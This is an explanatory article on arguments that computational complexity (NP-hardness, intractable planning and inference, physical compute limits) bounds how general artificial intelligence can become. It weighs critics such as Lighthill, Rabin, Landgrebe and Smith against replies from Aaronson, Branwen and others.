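# Arguments that computational limits bound the flexibility of artificial general intelligence

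## What a computational limit on general intelligence would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Some computer scientists, cognitive scientists and philosophers argue that mathematics limits how close machines can get to AGI. They say that planning, learning or modelling the world requires more computation than any machine could have, or is impossible for computers, so better engineering will not help. Much of the mathematics they cite is undisputed, and the disagreement is mostly about whether the theorems apply to real machines.

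Researchers disagree widely about AGI. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) hold in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible. Four scholars at UC San Diego concluded that current language models already are AGI, according to Erika Johnson of the same university. In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the concept of general intelligence, arguing that human intelligence is itself specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reported the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

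The disagreement arises partly because people are measuring different things. Flexibility, or generality, is the range of tasks and environments, including unfamiliar ones, in which one system performs well. To prove a limit on it, one must first specify how wide that range is and what counts as performing well. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) sorts existing definitions of AGI by whether a system must do tasks immediately or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include anything at all, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition is at the wide end and covers every computable environment. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is optimal on average over all of these environments, but is itself uncomputable. A theorem about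 such a wide range may not apply to a machine that learns what people can learn.

### Three different claims

Landgrebe and Smith make the boldest claim, that AGI is impossible. They argue that human intelligence is the product of a complex system that no obtainable mathematical model can capture. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Kolokolova, Rich and colleagues accept that cognition is a form of computation but present a proof that creating human-level cognition is intractable.

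Other writers grant that AGI is possible but deny that it can far exceed people. The technologist Ramez Naam, whose argument the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen reconstructs in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, supposes that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of that mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could do twice the work, so its successor would be only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is 70% of the AI's own level, so runaway self-improvement would stall. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) argues more generally that even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up with problems whose computing requirements grow faster.

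Goldfeder and colleagues defend a third position, that no system, including a human, is good at everything. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. They argue that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. This position is compatible with powerful AI, and they want the field to aim at systems that learn to surpass humans at anything important.

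Writers on both sides conflate these positions, which have different implications for AGI. A proof that no system can handle every computable task is not evidence against AGI, because people cannot handle every computable task either. Anyone who argues for a limit just above the human level concedes that machines can reach that level.

### Computable, feasible and hard

In the theory of computation, a problem is a family of questions, usually an infinite one, and an algorithm solves the problem only if it answers every question correctly. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that some problems have no algorithm. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Such problems are called uncomputable, and extra time or memory does not make them solvable.

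Uncomputability is hard to use as an argument against AGI. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) imagines a table that lists every possible conversation up to some generous length, say 10²⁰ bits, with a suitable human reply beside each. The table would not fit inside the observable universe, but it is finite, and a computer can in principle look up entries in any finite table. So if machines cannot pass a conversational test of bounded length, the reason must be that the task requires too much time, memory or program length. Critics must then say how much it requires, which is the kind of question complexity theory studies.

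The satisfiability problem, or SAT, shows how cost enters. An instance is a logical formula such as

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each letter makes the whole formula true. Here one does: A and C true, B false. Planners meet the same problem when they check whether a set of requirements is consistent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the scheduling of conference sessions and the design of circuit boards as examples. The obvious method is to try every combination. Three letters allow eight combinations, and each further letter doubles the number, so n letters allow 2ⁿ. The table compares that exponential growth with two polynomial rates, in which the number of steps is a fixed power of n.

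| Steps required | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion a second | about a microsecond | about 13 days | about 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware barely helps with the bottom rows. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more letters in the same time.

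Complexity theorists count an algorithm as efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in the size of the input, and they call a problem intractable if it has no such algorithm. This convention can mislead in extreme cases. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential, yet in practice it would be far quicker than one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Aaronson defends the convention on the ground that polynomial-time algorithms have so often turned out to be fast in practice, and exponential-time ones slow.

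The debate often refers to two classes of problem, P and NP. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard the solution is to find. SAT belongs to NP because a single pass through the formula can test an assignment. Nobody knows whether SAT also belongs to P. Most complexity theorists assume that P and NP differ, but they have no proof.

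SAT is central because other problems can be reduced to it, which means translated into it in a way that preserves the answers. One example is the question whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Each country gets three letters, meaning "is red", "is green" and "is blue", and one clause requiring at least one of them to be true. Each border gets three clauses, which forbid the two neighbours to share red, green or blue. A map with k countries and b borders becomes a formula with 3k letters and k + 3b clauses, and the formula is satisfiable exactly when three colours are enough. A fast method for SAT would therefore give a fast method for map colouring. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin found that every problem in NP can be reduced to SAT in polynomial time, a result that lecture notes from the University of Exeter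 present as Cook's theorem.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way. If P and NP differ, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Rewriting map colouring as SAT shows that map colouring is no harder than SAT. To show that a model of intelligence is NP-hard, a critic has to translate in the other direction, encoding arbitrary logical formulas as cases of that model.

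All of this concerns the worst case. The cost of an algorithm at size n is by convention the largest number of steps it takes on any input of that size:

t(n) = max { time(x) : x has size n }

A single family of hard inputs is enough to make t(n) exponential, even if the algorithm is fast on all other inputs. Average-case cost is the typical number of steps on inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution, and it can be far lower. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, illustrates the gap with Tetris. Researchers proved certain questions about Tetris NP-hard by translating logic problems into sequences of falling blocks. Because those sequences were constructed for the proof, it doesn't establish how hard it is to play well on the random sequences that players meet.

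### Four questions for any such argument

An argument that computation limits general intelligence has three steps, and it can fail at any of them. The critic must choose a formal problem, show that it is hard, and show that this hardness applies to machines that somebody might build.

Any theorem about computational limits applies to a formal problem that stands in for intelligence, not to intelligence itself. In his lookup-table argument, Aaronson treats intelligence as a function from the conversation so far to the next reply. Legg and Hutter treat it as the achievement of goals across all computable environments. If the chosen problem requires an exact optimum but people get by with good-enough solutions, its difficulty is poor evidence about human-level machines.

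Hardness results also differ in whether they have been proved or depend on a conjecture. The halting problem is unconditionally uncomputable, whereas NP-hardness implies intractability only if P and NP differ. That assumption is reasonable, and few of the arguments depend on it, but other conditions are common. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) tabulates several dozen impossibility results and marks some as unproved and others as proved only "under strict assumptions" or "under degenerate conditions". Rapaport, in *Will AI Succeed?*, observes that only a logical or mathematical argument could establish that cognition is uncomputable, and that no such argument is as generally accepted as the one for the halting problem.

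A critic with a sound theorem about a sensible problem must still show that the cases that arise in practice are among the hard ones. Researchers know roughly which random SAT formulas are hard. A formula with few clauses relative to its number of variables can nearly always be satisfied, while one with very many almost certainly cannot. Algorithms are slowest at the threshold between the two. Researchers have no comparable knowledge of everyday tasks, and Mole points out that scientists rarely know how often a brain or a machine would encounter the hard cases. Walsh concedes this but holds that some problems are hard even to approximate well.

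The last question is whether the limit binds machines more tightly than it binds human brains.

### Machines and brains

Theorems about computation concern Turing machines, which are idealised computers. Two assumptions extend these theorems to brains. The first is the Church–Turing thesis, which Mole states as the claim that a Turing machine can model the information processing in any physically possible system to any desired precision. The second is the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, that no physical system on a human scale is exponentially faster than a Turing machine. Neither can be proved. Mole thinks that quantum mechanics is the only likely source of exceptions to the second, and that the brain is probably too large and too warm for these exceptions to matter.

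If we accept both assumptions, an argument against AGI can also rule out human intelligence. If brains are physical computers, a proof that no physically feasible machine can do what human intelligence does would apply to them too, and would imply that human intelligence does not exist. Since it does exist, either the formal problem is a poor model of what people do, or people face only its easier cases.

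Cognitive scientists have long used this reasoning to reject theories of the mind. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes the Tractable Cognition Thesis, which holds that a model of a cognitive ability must be tractable, and a stricter version that limits cognitive functions to those computable in polynomial time. A theory on which the mind solves arbitrary SAT instances would fail that test and be rejected.

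People do not seem to escape the difficulty. In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) gave volunteers up to 110 seconds to solve each of a series of SAT puzzles, which showed clauses as light bulbs and letters as switches. Average accuracy was 87%. Participants spent longer on the puzzles near the threshold where SAT is hardest for algorithms, and still did worse on them. Other volunteers showed the same loss of accuracy on a route-finding problem. The formulas had only five letters, so the experiment gives evidence about which cases people find hard, but not about how the difficulty grows with size.

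A critic could reply that brains are not computers in the relevant sense, or not efficient ones. In that case, Aaronson suggests, the human advantage could lie in tasks unrelated to the usual hard problems, or in special cases with a pattern that people notice and algorithms miss. One of his examples is a SAT formula stating that 1,001 pigeons fit into 1,000 holes with no sharing. Large classes of algorithms need exponentially many steps to refute formulas of this type, whereas a person sees at once why they can't be true. But a program can also be written to count the pigeons and holes. The critic would need to explain why no efficient program could ever detect such patterns, and Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence that this is so.

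Landgrebe and Smith avoid the contradiction in a less familiar way. They are strict materialists who argue that nobody can obtain a model of the brain's dynamics, because it would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They do not claim that the dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. Their argument is therefore about what engineers can find out rather than what computers can compute, and it needs the extra premise that a machine could match human performance only by using such a model.

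The remaining option is to limit the claim to one method of building AI. If the theorem is that learning from data cannot produce human-like behaviour with a feasible amount of computation, the existence of brains does not directly refute it, because nobody built a brain that way. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues is of this type, and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that it fails for a separate reason, an unjustified assumption about the data. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested a more general version to Aaronson, in which an efficient program for human-like conversation might exist but take exponential resources to find. Evolution did find brains, but it took some four billion years, so its success is only weak evidence that engineers with fewer resources could find such a program. Aaronson also notes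 that nobody can yet calculate from first principles whether four billion years was a long or a short time for the task.

The comparison with brains supports one of the more modest claims, since Goldfeder and colleagues themselves assert that humans face the same limits. Those who argue for a ceiling near the human level also start from shared limits, but they need more than that, because two systems subject to the same theorem can differ enormously in speed, memory and the quality of their shortcuts. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's observation that robots bent on defeating humanity would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time, and would only need imperfect heuristics better than the ones evolution gave people.

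## Combinatorial explosion in planning and inference

Critics have argued since the early 1970s that general-purpose AI would require too much computation. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who worked outside AI, to survey the field as grant applications increased. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey appeared in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), alongside comments from four specialists.

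Lighthill found researchers disappointed with the previous 25 years and singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. A program that draws on a store of knowledge has to combine items from it, and the number of possible combinations grows explosively as the store grows. In theorem proving, he wrote, this growth quickly cancelled any advantage from faster computers. In speech recognition, learning seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. The programs that worked relied on detailed human knowledge of one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred molecular structures from mass-spectrometer data. Lighthill concluded that specialised automation had succeeded but attempts at generality had been disappointing. His report, an early argument about flexibility, damaged British confidence in AI for almost a decade.

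Lighthill saw programs fail and attributed the failures to the growth in combinations, but he offered no proof. John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, remarked that Lighthill listed many authors but no specific papers. Some of Lighthill's predictions were also wrong. For example, he thought that machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach. A large number of combinations is an obstacle only if every method has to go through them, and showing that requires a theorem.

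Michael Rabin, a logician and computer scientist, offered theorems a year later in *Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence* (1974). Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, reconstruct his case. Rabin began with Presburger arithmetic, the part of arithmetic that has addition but no multiplication. A typical statement in it is that every whole number is either twice some number or one more than twice some number. An algorithm can decide whether any such statement is true. But Rabin and Michael Fischer proved that for every such algorithm, once n is large enough, some statement of length n takes more than

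2^(2^(cn)) steps,

where c is a fixed positive constant. If cn is 5, that is about 4 billion steps. A statement twice as long makes cn equal to 10, and the figure rises to about 10³⁰⁸. Unlike NP-hardness, this result doesn't depend on any conjecture about P and NP.

Rabin's theorem guarantees that a hard statement exists at every sufficiently great length, but it does not show how many there are or whether anybody would want to prove them. It therefore does not establish his suggestion that general-purpose theorem provers would fail on fairly short sentences "very often, perhaps even almost always".

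Dean and Naibo defend an updated version, which they call the Lighthill–Rabin argument. No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from the standard axioms, so they expect finding proofs to stay difficult for computers for essentially the same reason it is difficult for people. They said the argument's relevance would be undermined if automated methods resolved a longstanding open question, but in 2024 they knew of no high-profile example. AI has since proved finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics and proposed a proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). The theorems Dean and Naibo cite remain true, but they were a poor basis for predicting what machines would be able to prove.

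### Planning with full information

Planning is a better test of generality than theorem proving, because almost any agent has to do it. The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of world states, a set of actions, and tables that give, for each state and action, the probability of each next state and the reward. The planner looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over either a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, or an unlimited future.

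Planning is tractable if the agent always knows the current state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that this problem is P-complete. It has polynomial-time algorithms, but it is among the hardest problems in P, so many parallel processors probably cannot speed it up dramatically.

One of these algorithms, dynamic programming, works backwards. It finds the best last action for every state, then uses the values of those actions to find the best second-to-last action, and so on to the start. Suppose there are 100 states, 3 actions and 10 steps. A policy specifies an action for each state at each step, so there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁴⁷⁷. Dynamic programming finds the best one with about 10 × 100 × 3 × 100 = 300,000 small calculations. A laptop can do these instantly, though the problem would be intractable by Lighthill's kind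 of counting.

However, the running time is polynomial in the number of states. People usually describe a situation by its features rather than by listing its states, and 50 yes-or-no features already allow about 10¹⁵ states. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that for very compact descriptions, no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. For unlimited horizons, *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) cites a 1997 proof by Michael Littman that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and its hardest members provably lie outside P, so this form of planning is intractable even if P equals NP.

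### Planning with partial information

Agents seldom know the full state of the world. A doctor, for example, sees symptoms and test results but not the disease. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives only observations, which depend probabilistically on the hidden state. A single observation may be ambiguous, so the best action can depend on everything the agent has seen so far. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues define a policy as a rule that assigns an action to every possible sequence of observations.

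Such policies are numerous even in a toy problem. Take 3 actions, 2 possible observations and 10 steps. The agent makes its first choice before it has observed anything. After one observation it can be in 2 situations, after two observations in 4, and before its last action in 512. That makes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

decision points. Each allows 3 actions, so there are 3¹⁰²³ plans, or about 10⁴⁸⁸. Checking them one at a time is out of the question.

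But a planner does not have to check them one at a time. It can build a tree that branches on each action and observation, calculate how likely each hidden state is at every point, and then work back from the last step, keeping the best action at each choice. The tree for this problem has about 36 million action branches, which an ordinary computer can handle, so the figure of 10⁴⁸⁸ greatly exaggerates the difficulty of a ten-step plan. However, every additional step makes the tree six times larger. With 40 steps it has about 8 × 10³⁰ action branches, and a computer that evaluated a billion per second would need about 250 trillion years.

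Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning over a limited horizon with partial observation is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program can explore the tree of possible actions and observations one branch at a time and forget each branch when it finishes, so it needs little memory but a great deal of time. Because PSPACE includes every problem in NP, a polynomial-time algorithm for partially observed planning would yield one for SAT and every other problem in NP. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, but assuming that it is larger is even safer than assuming that P and NP differ.

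A planner may not need a separate instruction for every history, since a real machine would use a compact rule. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* finds that restricting plans to compact rules moves the problem into a lower complexity class, NP^PP, which still contains all of NP. Even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is hard, because the calculation must account for all the ways chance events could unfold.

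### Planning without a deadline

Planning under partial observation becomes uncomputable when the horizon is unlimited. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can determine, for every problem, whether some plan has a probability of success above a chosen threshold. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), this is true even in the simplest case, where the agent observes nothing and its plan is a list of actions.

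Planning can be undecidable even in a small world. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote (2025) constructed a system with seven states and a handful of possible inputs. In planning terms, each input is an action that an agent takes without observing the results. Even when the system is fixed and only the starting probabilities vary, no algorithm can determine in every case whether some sequence of actions leaves the system in one particular state with a probability above 1/7.

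His proof uses the Post correspondence problem, a word puzzle that mathematicians already knew was undecidable. Given a list of word pairs, such as (a, ab) and (bc, c), the solver must find a sequence of pairs whose first words and second words spell the same string. Here the first pair followed by the second works, since a + bc and ab + c both spell abc. A solution may be arbitrarily long, so a failed search never proves that none exists. Rote wrote the words as decimal fractions and built them into the transition probabilities, so that choosing an action corresponds to adding a pair. The final probability exceeds 1/7 exactly when the two strings match.

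The margin by which it exceeds 1/7 shrinks exponentially as the strings lengthen. Madani and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal plan is uncomputable if plans can be arbitrarily long and distant rewards count as much as immediate ones. This partly answers the objection that the result doesn't matter because no real agent would care about a difference in the thousandth decimal place.

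Discounting future rewards makes near-optimal planning computable. Suppose each step's reward counts for only 90% as much as the previous step's, and no reward exceeds 1. Everything after step 100 adds less than 0.0003 to the total, so a planner can solve the 100-step problem and come that close to the optimum. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* lists even near-optimal solutions of the discounted problem as undecidable, which is too strong if "near-optimal" means within a fixed margin of the best total. Limiting the agent's memory has a similar effect. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that the unlimited-horizon problem is NP-complete if the agent must use a stationary policy, which ignores past observations. For machines with deadlines, discounting or limited memory, planning is therefore intractable rather than uncomputable.

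### Several agents with separate observations

Bernstein and colleagues studied teams whose members share a goal but see different things, such as robots playing football without being able to communicate freely. Each member has to choose its actions from its own observations. Adding a second agent with the same options to the toy problem above raises the number of joint plans to 3²⁰⁴⁶, or about 10⁹⁷⁶. More importantly, the tree method stops working. A lone planner can find the best action after one sequence of observations without considering sequences it did not see. In a team, each member's best action depends on what the others would do after every sequence they might have seen.

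The problem is NEXP-complete even with two agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Bernstein and colleagues proved this result using the puzzle of covering a square board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles obey given matching rules. The puzzle's description can be very short, because 40 binary digits can specify a board with a trillion squares along each side. In their construction, a random process picks two squares, tells each agent about only one of them, and asks each agent which tile belongs there. The agents are sure to avoid a penalty only if they both answer from a single valid tiling of the whole board. Finding a good joint plan for a small planning problem therefore amounts to solving an enormous puzzle.

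Since theorists have proved that P and NEXP differ, this result again does not depend on a conjecture. It applies to teams that cannot pool their observations. If the members shared all their observations immediately, a central planner could treat them as one agent, and the problem would be in PSPACE again.

### Inference from evidence

Before it plans, an agent has to work out what its evidence implies. A common model for this is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. Inference means calculating the probability of one variable given the observed values of others. In a medical network that links diseases to symptoms, for instance, this could be the probability of a disease given a fever and a rash.

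Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. One can see why by turning a SAT formula into a network. Give each letter in the formula a variable that is true with probability 1/2. Add a variable for each clause, which is true exactly when the clause is satisfied, and a final variable that is true when all the clauses are. Then

P(final variable is true) = number of satisfying assignments / 2ⁿ.

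The earlier formula, (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C), has two satisfying assignments out of eight, so the probability is 1/4. For an unsatisfiable formula, it is zero. A program that could calculate such probabilities quickly could therefore solve SAT quickly. It could also count the solutions, which seems to be harder than solving SAT.

Inference remains NP-hard even if a rough answer is acceptable, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993. A program that estimated conditional probabilities with an error of less than 1/2, which is barely better than no information, could be used to solve SAT. It would first estimate the probability that A is true, given that the whole formula is true. If the estimate is above 1/2, the real probability is above zero, so some solution makes A true. Otherwise the real probability is below 1, so some solution makes A false. One then fixes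 A to that value, simplifies the formula and repeats with B. After n estimates every variable has a value, and a quick check shows whether the assignment works.

The networks in these proofs contain probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 because they imitate logical rules. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) specifies that approximation is hard for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Noisy evidence may not produce probabilities this extreme. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* adds that an agent might sample likely explanations without computing their probabilities, and that sampling is sometimes easier.

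| Problem | Complexity | Assumption needed for intractability |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, state known, every state listed | P-complete | None: the problem is tractable |
| Planning, state known, compact description, unlimited horizon | EXPTIME-complete | None |
| Planning, state partly hidden, limited horizon | PSPACE-complete | P differs from PSPACE |
| Planning, state partly hidden, unlimited horizon | Uncomputable | None |
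| Two or more agents with separate observations, limited horizon | NEXP-complete | None |
| Bayesian inference, exact or approximate | NP-hard | P differs from NP |

A general agent would seem to need to solve all the problems in the table, because it has to infer the state of the world from partial evidence, plan under the remaining uncertainty, and coordinate with others. If generality means doing these things optimally in every environment the models can describe, the theorems rule it out, unconditionally for several of the problems. They also rule it out for people, and none of them shows that the hard cases arise in ordinary life.

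### How much computation physics allows

Complexity theory describes how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, but it doesn't by itself set a maximum solvable size. Physical limits on computation can set one. In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann argued from quantum mechanics and relativity that a gram of matter can process at most about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, would process about 10⁹³ bits. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang.

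Exponential growth quickly reaches even numbers as large as these. If a search uses one operation for each combination of true and false values, 10¹²⁰ operations are enough for just under 400 yes-or-no variables. With the same number of operations, the tree method could search about 154 steps ahead in the toy planning problem.

Technological growth does little to extend brute-force search. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which includes better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware performance per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, then round the product, 11.25, down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10¹⁰, or about 2³³, so a brute-force search could handle only about 33 more variables.

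| Computing budget | Yes-or-no variables, brute force | Steps in the toy planning problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ operations | 99 | 38 |
| The same after ten years of tenfold growth | 132 | 51 |
| Earth-mass computer over the age of the Earth | about 308 | about 119 |
| Observable universe since the Big Bang | about 398 | about 154 |

The figure of 33 is generous because it includes the factor of 3 for progress in training neural networks, which may not help a program that checks every combination. Without that factor, ten years of growth would add about 19 variables. For a problem whose computation grows as n², by contrast, the full factor of 10¹⁰ would allow inputs 100,000 times as large.

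The calculation applies to machines that rely on exhaustive search, and to other methods only if they also take exponential time. It is less certain than it used to be that they do. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that SAT requires exponential time in the worst case even when each clause has only three literals. A refutation would not make SAT tractable, but it would mean that clever algorithms could solve much larger problems than brute force can.

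### Whether hardware will stop improving first

Engineering limits may matter long before cosmic ones. In December 2025, Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that people discussing AGI treat computation as an abstraction when it is a physical process. Chips have to move data as well as calculate with it, and moving data farther takes more resources. In his view, graphics processors stopped improving much in performance for their cost around 2018, and later gains came from features that engineers can introduce only once, such as arithmetic with fewer digits. He expected scaling to stop producing gains within a year or two because steady progress in AI requires exponentially growing resources. He set a high standard for AGI by including physical work.

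Dan Fu of UC San Diego replied the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He accepted that physical limits exist but denied that AI was close to them. He said large training runs used only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, which left room to improve even without better chips. He added that the models then available had been trained on older hardware than the clusters companies were building.

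Neither essay contains a theorem about intelligence. Without an estimate of how much computation AGI requires, Dettmers cannot show that a slowdown in hardware progress puts it out of reach. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is evidently physically possible with little power, though perhaps not on the chips we know how to make. Falling prices support Fu's argument about efficiency. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen between five- and thirteenfold a year since 2023. But cheaper access to existing abilities is weaker evidence about new ones, which were the main subject of Dettmers's forecast.

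The hardness argument still has defenders in the technology industry. Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, restates it as reassurance in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (April 2026). He argues that complexity theory applies to every possible program, so a superintelligent machine would face the same intractable problems as everyone else. He suggests that engineers could deliberately build barriers out of such problems, as cryptographers do, and he also expects hard problems to arise often enough in nature to constrain machines without anyone's help. The essay is an opinion piece and does not measure how often they arise. Cryptographers, by contrast, choose their keys so that an attacker will face a hard case.

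## From worst-case hardness to real tasks

Outside cryptography, nobody chooses a machine's problems in order to defeat it. A theorem that hard cases exist therefore needs several further premises before it limits what machines can do. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* supplies them, reconstructing the argument that hard problems will keep AI from mattering much:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or harder.
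2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore handle only slightly larger tasks than its rivals.
4. Handling slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers every premise questionable or false. Only the claims about hard tasks and small sizes directly concern flexibility. The others concern how far machines can surpass people, and refuting them would not show that any machine performs well across many tasks.

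### Typical cases

SAT solvers, which engineers use in computer security and software checking, provide the clearest evidence that an NP-hard problem can be easy in practice. They avoid most of the search by following forced moves. Consider the formula

A and (not A or B) and (not B or C) and (not C or D or E).

A must be true, which forces B and then C to be true, leaving only D and E open. The five letters allow 32 combinations, but the solver has settled three of the letters without guessing. When it can deduce nothing more, it guesses a value for one of the remaining letters, works out the consequences and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction. Dean and Naibo attribute modern solvers' speed to good rules for choosing the next letter and for backtracking.

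Forced moves can settle enormous formulas. Branwen quotes 2012 results by Jussi Rintanen, who translated planning problems into SAT. One benchmark problem about satellites became a formula with 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses. The number of possible assignments has about six million digits. Rintanen's planner found a solution in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to retract a guess.

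Other formulas are far harder for their size. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used a solver to show that if you colour each whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some a, b and c with a² + b² = c² must all have the same colour. Dean and Naibo report that the decisive formula had 3,745 variables, about a five-thousandth as many as the satellite problem. Solving it took more than four years of processor time, and the resulting certificate filled over 200 terabytes.

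Engineers keep using solvers where solvers work, so industrial success shows that many useful problems are easy but not how many are hard.

### Approximation and randomness

An agent can also settle for a nearly optimal answer. The travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities. Branwen notes that researchers have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they also had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one.

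Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that approximating can be as hard as solving exactly. Dagum and Luby's theorem on Bayesian networks is one example. Cognitive scientists often defended intractable models of the mind by saying that the brain only approximates them. The three replied that anyone who uses this defense has to show that the approximation is tractable.

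The travelling salesman problem is another example. Take n towns joined by some roads, and ask whether a tour can visit every town once using only those roads. This question is NP-hard. Now give each road a length of 1 and each missing road a length of 1,000n + 1. If a tour by road exists, the shortest tour has length n. If none exists, every tour is longer than 1,000n. A program that guaranteed a tour no more than 1,000 times as long as the best one would therefore answer the original question. Approximation works well for real journeys because the distances used in this proof can't occur on a real map, where a direct route is never longer than a detour.

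A reported proof of the Unique Games conjecture from October 2026 strengthens the critics' case. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that OpenAI had released the proof with a certificate in Lean. The conjecture holds, roughly, that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation will do (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, 2026). Suppose an organiser wants to split a crowd into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up on opposite sides. Tossing a coin for each person separates half the pairs on average, and a better polynomial-time method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing more than that is NP-hard, and Aaronson reported that it sets similar limits for a range of other optimisation problems. These limits apply only to guarantees, so a program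 may still do much better than 87.8% on nearly every crowd it is given.

The coin-tossing method relies on randomness, which is another of Branwen's ways round hardness. Randomness can be very effective, for example in testing whether a complicated algebraic expression always equals zero. Multiplying out 100 brackets with two terms each could produce 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but we can substitute random numbers instead. If the expression has degree 100 and we draw each value from 10,000 possibilities, a non-zero expression will come out as zero at most 1% of the time. Five independent trials reduce the chance of error to at most one in ten billion.

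Nobody has found a way to make NP-hard problems tractable with random choices, and most theorists expect that deterministic programs can replace randomised ones with at most a polynomial slowdown. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists a proof that randomness adds no power to programs with very little memory. Randomness is probably the least useful way for a general agent to get around worst-case hardness.

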